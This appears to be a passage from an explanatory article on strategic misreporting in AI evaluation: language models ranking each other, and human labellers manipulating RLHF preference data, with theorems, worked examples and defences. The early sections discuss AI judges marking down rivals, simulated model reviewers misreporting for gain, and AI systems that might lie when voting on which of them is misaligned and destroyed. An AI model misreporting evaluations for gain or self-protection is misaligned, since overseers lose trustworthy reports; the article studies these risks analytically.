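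Splitting the models into two sides that rate only each other, with each developer's models kept together, would protect against a developer that trains its model to mark down rivals. The 12 models in the study by Margalit and colleagues came from nine developers. With six models on each side, every answer would get six ratings instead of 11. Merging the two lists would be a bigger problem, because a random split into equal halves puts the two best models on the same side about 45% of the time. The organiser could use questions with known answers to decide which places each side gets, without relying on any model's opinion.

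### Bias or strategy

A model may prefer its own answers for reasons unrelated to winning. It may recognise its own style, or still have the misconception that produced the answer. This bias should be about the same whether or not the ratings count. Strategic misreporting depends on what the judge can gain, so it should appear when there is a prize and target the rivals that matter most. Leaving out self-ratings removes a model's bias towards its own answers but still lets it mark down its rivals.

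The two peer-ranking studies provide evidence only of bias. Gao and colleagues say that they did not study strategic behaviour, and Margalit and colleagues describe their models as prompted evaluators that do not try to optimise their rank. Neither study compared ratings that affected the judge's rank with ratings that did not. A direct test would have the same models grade the same answers in two rounds and mention in only one round that the highest-ranked model wins something. Lower grades for close rivals in that round would be evidence of strategy.

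The nearest evidence so far comes from the simulated conferences with language-model reviewers, which show that models can misreport for gain when a prompt points out the opportunity. They do not show that models look for such opportunities themselves. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* considers a higher-stakes proposal to have AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and to destroy the misaligned ones. It calls it naive to assume that a system at risk would report truthfully on the others. This argument is based on incentives rather than observed behaviour, but in such a case an organiser could not safely wait for observations before adopting an impartial rule.

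## Training AI on preferences from labellers who want a particular result

Companies that build AI assistants usually ask people, called preference labellers, to read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. The companies fit a Bradley–Terry model to many such choices, as Arena does with votes, but they train a program to produce the scores. This program, called a reward model, can also score responses that nobody has compared. The companies then train the assistant to give high-scoring responses more often. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

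The method is impartial by definition because labellers are not candidates, so their reports cannot affect whether they win. But a labeller may want the assistant to praise a product or lean towards a political party, and any label they give might help bring that about. In peer selection, an organiser can often separate what raters affect from what they care about, whereas these labellers both affect and care about the assistant's behaviour.

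Labellers who want a particular result are like voters in an ordinary election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies when voters may rank the candidates in any order, at least three candidates can win, and the rule uses no randomness. Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

### How one labeller can steer the assistant

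Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what this means for training. They describe each response by d features, such as length or politeness, and assume that labeller i values response a to prompt s at

$$r_i(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the amount of feature j in the response and $\theta_{ij}$ is the weight that the labeller gives it. Labellers choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so their choices reveal their weights. Someone who picks the more polite response 95% of the time cares more about politeness than someone who picks it 60% of the time. To misreport, a labeller chooses as if they had different weights. The trainer wants to maximise welfare, which is the labellers' average benefit from the assistant's responses.

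The simplest example has two labellers and two possible responses. Response a has a value of 0.5 for each of two features, and response b has 0.75 for the first and 0 for the second. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature, and labeller 2 only about the second.

| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, honest weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2, honest weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
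| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Labeller 1 gets response b and gains 0.25 by pretending to dislike the second feature. Methods that maximise the benefit of the worst-off labeller have a similar weakness, because a labeller can pretend to be worse off than they are.

A labeller can do far more damage by lying about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten labellers give accuracy a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand. Response a scores 0.9999 for accuracy. Response b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for mentioning the brand and 0.99995 for rhyming, which no labeller values. If the eleventh labeller claims to give rhyming a weight of 10, b's total rises to 9.9995, just above a's 9.999. The trainer picks b, and the labellers' true total benefit falls from about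 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one labeller can destroy almost all of the total benefit.

This works because the eleventh labeller may claim a weight ten times as large as anybody else's. The trainer could prevent that by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall length, but the method still would not be strategyproof. In the two-labeller example, the false weights would shrink to (0.71, −0.71), and b would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

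### Why strategyproof training can fail badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that no strategyproof method with k labellers can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. Their proof turns an election into a training problem:

1. Take an election with k voters, and turn each candidate into a response with one feature of its own.
2. Give each labeller a weight of 1 for that voter's favourite, slightly less than 1 for the second choice, and almost zero for the rest.
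3. Run the training method and declare the response it chooses the winner. If no labeller can gain by misreporting, no voter can either, so the method is now a strategyproof voting rule.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting to a deterministic method, then either one labeller is a dictator, whose first choice always wins, or only two responses can ever win. Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B a close second, while everybody else ranks B first and A last. The method picks A. If there are k labellers and each values a response between 0 and 1, A's total value can be about 1 while B's is almost k. If only two responses can win, the method must pick one of them even when all the labellers agree that both are nearly worthless and that a third is excellent.

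Choosing the response by lottery does not remove this limit. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof lottery can only mix rules that let one labeller decide with rules that choose between two fixed responses. Suppose that every labeller has a different favourite but all share a second choice. A labeller who decides alone will not pick the shared choice. The two-response rules can give only a few responses a good chance of winning, so when there are many responses, the shared choice may have little chance.

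With ten labellers the limit is 10%. If no response has a negative value for anyone, a trainer can reach this limit by picking a labeller at random and giving that person their favourite response, since everybody then has a one-in-ten chance of their best outcome. The worst case requires labellers who agree on little except a compromise, whereas real labellers probably agree on many comparisons, such as preferring a correct answer to a wrong one. But to guarantee more than 1/k, a trainer has to assume something about the labellers' wishes or about what the assistant can do.

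### Taking the median

The median shows how such an assumption can help. Suppose five labellers want an assistant's level of caution to be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If the trainer uses the mean and everyone reports honestly, the level is 0.46. The first labeller can lower it to 0.22, close to the 0.2 they want, by reporting −1. The median is 0.4 whether the first labeller reports 0.2 or −1. This labeller can change it only by reporting more than 0.4, which moves it further from what they want.

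This assumes that each labeller wants the result as near as possible to their own value. In the linear setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues, labellers instead want as much or as little of a feature as possible. Their method therefore takes the median of the labellers' weights for each feature. It estimates each labeller's weights from their choices, and finds a range of other weights that fit those choices nearly as well. It then trains the assistant to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians within these ranges.

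The method assumes that the trainer can set every feature independently of the others. The assistant should then show as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. A labeller who wants more politeness gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median weight on politeness is positive, the assistant is already as polite as it can be. If it is negative, most labellers want less politeness, and increasing a weight that is already positive doesn't change the median.

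Features are often correlated in practice. For example, a more detailed response is usually longer. A labeller can then sometimes gain by misreporting, even when the median of each weight is used. Suppose three labellers with weights (2, 0.8), (1, 1) and (1, 0) compare responses a and b from the table above. The median weights are 1 and 0.8, so a beats b by 0.9 to 0.75. The first labeller slightly prefers b, and can make it win by reporting (2, 0), which lowers the second median to zero.

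Even with independent features, a small temptation remains because the trainer has to estimate the weights, and an error can change the sign of a median. If each labeller makes n comparisons, then with probability 1 − δ a labeller gains at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting, where C is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is large if labeller i's comparisons say little about some of the ways the assistant could behave. Estimates of ordinary performance usually need good data only about the best behaviour. Here the data must cover every behaviour, because a lie could push the assistant towards any of them.

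The second bound limits how far welfare falls short of the best possible:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as labellers join. The second comes from estimation errors, and it grows with the number of labellers. To keep the second term from growing when the number of labellers doubles, each of them has to make about four times as many comparisons, so the trainer needs eight times as many in total.

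The first term also relies on the median approaching the mean in a large group, which happens only if preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average. Suppose six of every ten labellers mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and the other four love it, with a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are. The assistant then avoids the feature, although using it would produce more welfare.

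### Letting labellers choose but not exaggerate

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) identifies a case in which ordinary training is already strategyproof. It also assumes that labellers value responses by adding up weighted features, and it proves that training an assistant on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery. For each choice between two responses, the lottery draws one of the labellers who judged it and copies that person's answer.

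If labellers' only task is to pick which of two responses they prefer, they can misreport only by picking the one they like less. Doing so makes the assistant more likely to give a response they like less, so they cannot gain by it.

Labellers whose honest choices would vary can also exaggerate a preference by picking the same response every time. Suppose one of ten labellers slightly prefers response A to B and would honestly pick it 60% of the time. By always picking A, this labeller raises the assistant's chance of giving A by four percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that labellers always gain by overstating their preferences, and always gain more by overstating them further.

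This kind of misreport would be almost impossible to catch, because the labeller never picks the response they like less, and some people would not call it a lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting by a labeller's weights rather than by individual answers, partly because manipulation is hard to distinguish from a labeller correcting their own random errors.

The result also assumes that the finished assistant chooses between the same pairs of responses, in the same proportions, as the labellers did. If the company trains the assistant to give whichever response has the highest score, the comparisons act much like a Borda count. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that labellers may then gain by misreporting. A labeller can lower the score of their favourite response's main rival by voting for a third response that has no chance of winning,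 as X's staff did in the leaderboard example.

In strategyproof rules of this kind, each labeller faces a menu of possible assistants determined by everyone else's reports, and the rule gives the labeller their favourite from that menu. This resembles the condition for an impartial prize, where everyone else's reports determine whether a rater wins.

The drawback is that the trainer has to ignore how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much welfare is lost under a random dictatorship, in which every participant has the same chance of deciding. They used people's choices between kidney patients, AI responses, recipients of donated food, and groups of characters in trolley problems, where saving one group means letting another die. The table compares the resulting welfare with the highest possible total.

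| Choices | Average split of opinion | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 83:17 | 15.7% |
| AI responses | 80:20 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76:24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 70:30 | 41.8% |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more. In theory it can be almost total, for example if a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes. But the percentages depend on the questionable assumption that people who choose more consistently care more, so someone who wavers because the question is hard counts as caring less.

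In the data on AI responses, which came from 2,387 labellers, some people were worse off under the random dictatorship than if the assistant had chosen at random. The same was true under ordinary training and the assistant with the highest total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to guarantee everyone a minimum, but that guarantee depends on how strong people say their preferences are, so it may reward labellers who exaggerate the harm they suffer.

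### Charging or weighting labellers

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments to make honesty the best strategy. In the experiments, several parties share one assistant, a version of the language model Llama 2. One party might want it to be harmless, for example, while another wants it to be funny. A party could gain by misreporting its preferences when there were no payments, but an honest report was always best once payments were added.

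Many such schemes extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which participants pay for the loss they cause to others. In the two-labeller example above, with values in dollars, the trainer picks b if labeller 1 lies. Labeller 2 then gets nothing instead of $0.50, so labeller 1 pays $0.50 and is left with a net benefit of $0.25. If labeller 1 is honest, the trainer picks a. The trainer would have picked a without labeller 1 too, so labeller 1 pays nothing and keeps a benefit of $0.50.

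But the honest labeller 2 has to pay $0.25, because labeller 1 would have got b if labeller 2 had not taken part. Such a payment may be reasonable for companies that jointly commission an assistant, but it makes little sense for a worker hired by the hour. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real cases.

A trainer can also reward honest labellers with more influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that current practice gives every labeller the same weight. They propose adjusting the weights over time, so that labellers whose feedback has proved accurate count for more. This appeals to the labellers who might misreport, because they want influence. However, the trainer has to measure accuracy, which is possible for a maths problem but hardly possible for the right tone for an answer about abortion.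 A labeller could also build up weight through honest work, then misreport on the few comparisons they care about.

### Screening and checking hired labellers

Companies already check whether their labellers agree with them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT project tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The researchers wanted labellers to apply the researchers' own standards, and described their work as "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

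Such a test would miss most targeted misreporting. Suppose a labeller would normally agree with the researchers 80% of the time, but reverses their honest choice on the 5% of comparisons that concern a favourite cause. Their agreement falls only to 77%, which still passes.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a statistical method to estimate how each label changes the reward model, which can show which labels matter most. One experiment simulates a labeller who weighs qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently from an expert. The two agree on about 73% of the 8,218 training comparisons, and the experiment uses another 432 comparisons for checking. With this method, an organiser can avoid re-marking everything, but needs an expert whose judgement they trust. The method's estimates also don't show whether a labeller who differs from the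 expert has a hidden aim or honestly disagrees.

Labellers increasingly get a suggested answer from an AI system, which they can accept or correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that paying labellers for accuracy then gives them less reason to work carefully. If the AI is wrong on only 1% of tasks, a labeller who accepts every suggestion is right 99% of the time, so careful work hardly raises their pay. They prove that as the AI improves, any payment based only on accuracy has to grow without limit to keep labellers working carefully.

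Their solution is to plant errors. With probability ρ, the organiser replaces the AI's suggestion with a wrong answer, and pays the labeller a bonus b for correcting it. In their simplest model, a labeller who puts in effort e catches a share e of the errors at a personal cost of $e^2/2$, and does best to choose

$$e=\rho b.$$

If the organiser plants errors in 5% of the tasks and pays a $10 bonus for each one caught, labellers catch half of them, and bonuses average $0.25 per task. In the same model, if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, an organiser who pays only for correct final answers would have to offer $50 per task to get the same effort.

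Planted errors are effective against lazy labellers, but a labeller who wants a particular political slant can correct every planted error and still favour one party elsewhere, unless the organiser plants errors on the same subject and knows for certain which answer is right.

### Users as labellers

Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses to a user's question and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted to find out, but many click carelessly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

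$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right).$$

A careless user has an η of zero and picks each model half the time. The company can estimate η from a user's past choices and discard labels from the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Training on only the most attentive 80% of users, rather than on everyone, raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points in the four main tests. When both responses in a comparison came from the same model, filtering users did not change the win rate, because there was no stronger model to prefer.

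The simulated users were careless but had no stake in the result, and the filter would probably not stop users who want a particular result. If μ is 0.74 and an attentive user reverses their honest choice in five of 50 comparisons, their estimated attentiveness falls only from 1 to about 0.8. Because users write their own prompts, someone with a cause can ask about it as often as they like and, as Cai and Li note, a company cannot hide questions with known answers among a user's prompts.

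### Misreporting compared with ordinary inconsistency

There is little public evidence that labellers misreport for gain. The research so far mostly proves or simulates what they could gain by misreporting, or deals with carelessness instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might promote narratives they favour, but give no case in which labellers did. Remedies are further developed than the evidence on how often labellers misreport. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviews payments, strategyproof training and peer prediction as ways to get honest feedback from labellers.

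The lack of evidence does not show that labellers are honest, because outsiders rarely know who supplied a company's labels or what those people wanted, and a labeller can defend most choices as a matter of taste. Hired labellers probably want most to keep their jobs, which may lead them to choose what they think the company wants, even if they disagree. That does no harm if the company wants its own standards applied, but it distorts the result if the company wants to know what the public thinks.

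There is better evidence that people answer inconsistently. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the same person had already answered, and people gave a different answer to 6.9% of these. If every answer is equally likely to be a slip, about 3.6% of answers are slips. Slips do less harm than the same number of lies in the same direction, because most slips cancel out. Among 10,000 evenly divided comparisons, 360 slips would typically leave one side about 38 answers ahead.

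However, inconsistent labellers do not always cancel each other out. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two sets of human ratings of AI conversations and prompts, inconsistent labellers leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. It also shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. To move an average that far by lying, about 13% of labellers would have to switch from one end of the scale to the other.

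Ghafouri and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to people who have no real opinion on a question, or who form one on the spot. For most companies, this is probably a bigger problem than strategic labellers. But dropping inconsistent labellers could make strategic labelling worse, because labellers who want a particular result are likely to be very consistent. If 4% of labellers are strategic and the company drops the least consistent 20%, none of whom are strategic, the strategic share rises to 5%.

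### Which defences carry over

Separating raters from the items they have a stake in works well in peer selection but much less well in preference training. An AI company can keep a drug maker's employees from labelling answers about that firm's drugs, but only if it knows who they work for, and it then loses some of the people who understand the subject best. Their labels on other topics can still affect answers about the drugs, because a reward model applies what it learns about one topic to others. And if the company wants the assistant to reflect the public's values, excluding everyone who cares about the outcome would leave out many of the people whose values it wants.

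Random assignment is easy to use with hired labellers, because the company can decide who sees which comparison. It can also hide which model wrote each response. If 1% of labellers share an aim and three people judge each comparison, labellers with that aim form a majority on about 0.03% of comparisons. If 30% share it, they form a majority on about 22%, so the company also needs a varied pool of labellers. Random assignment does not work for users, who choose their own prompts. The authorship test by Stelmakh and colleagues cannot be used with either group, because neither group has its own work in the contest.

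Audits suit questions with a right answer. For matters of taste, they would have to be extremely frequent. If an audit exposes only 10% of misreports and the penalty is ten times the gain, the company has to check 91% of the labels, by the earlier formula for audits. It would then be redoing most of the labelling and imposing its own taste.

Payments for honest reports can work if each labeller has little at stake. Under the training method that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, each of 1,000 labellers has a thousandth of the influence. If it is worth $1,000 to one of them that the assistant does exactly what they want instead of the opposite, they gain at most $1 by misreporting, and a modest bonus could outweigh that. But if a company or government values the same change at $10 million, it could offer each labeller up to $10,000 to lie, which is more than any ordinary bonus.

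Caps on influence carry over best, because they don't require a right answer or any knowledge of what labellers want. The trainer can limit how many comparisons each person supplies, count only which response they choose, or take a median. The drawback is that people with unusually strong needs count no more than people who hardly care, which accounts for losses like the 15.7% to 41.8% in the four datasets.

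The trainer also has to know which labels come from the same person. If the first of the five labellers in the median example opens two more accounts and reports 0.2 from each, the median falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A company can check the identity of the people it hires, but checking every user would be expensive and deter some of them.
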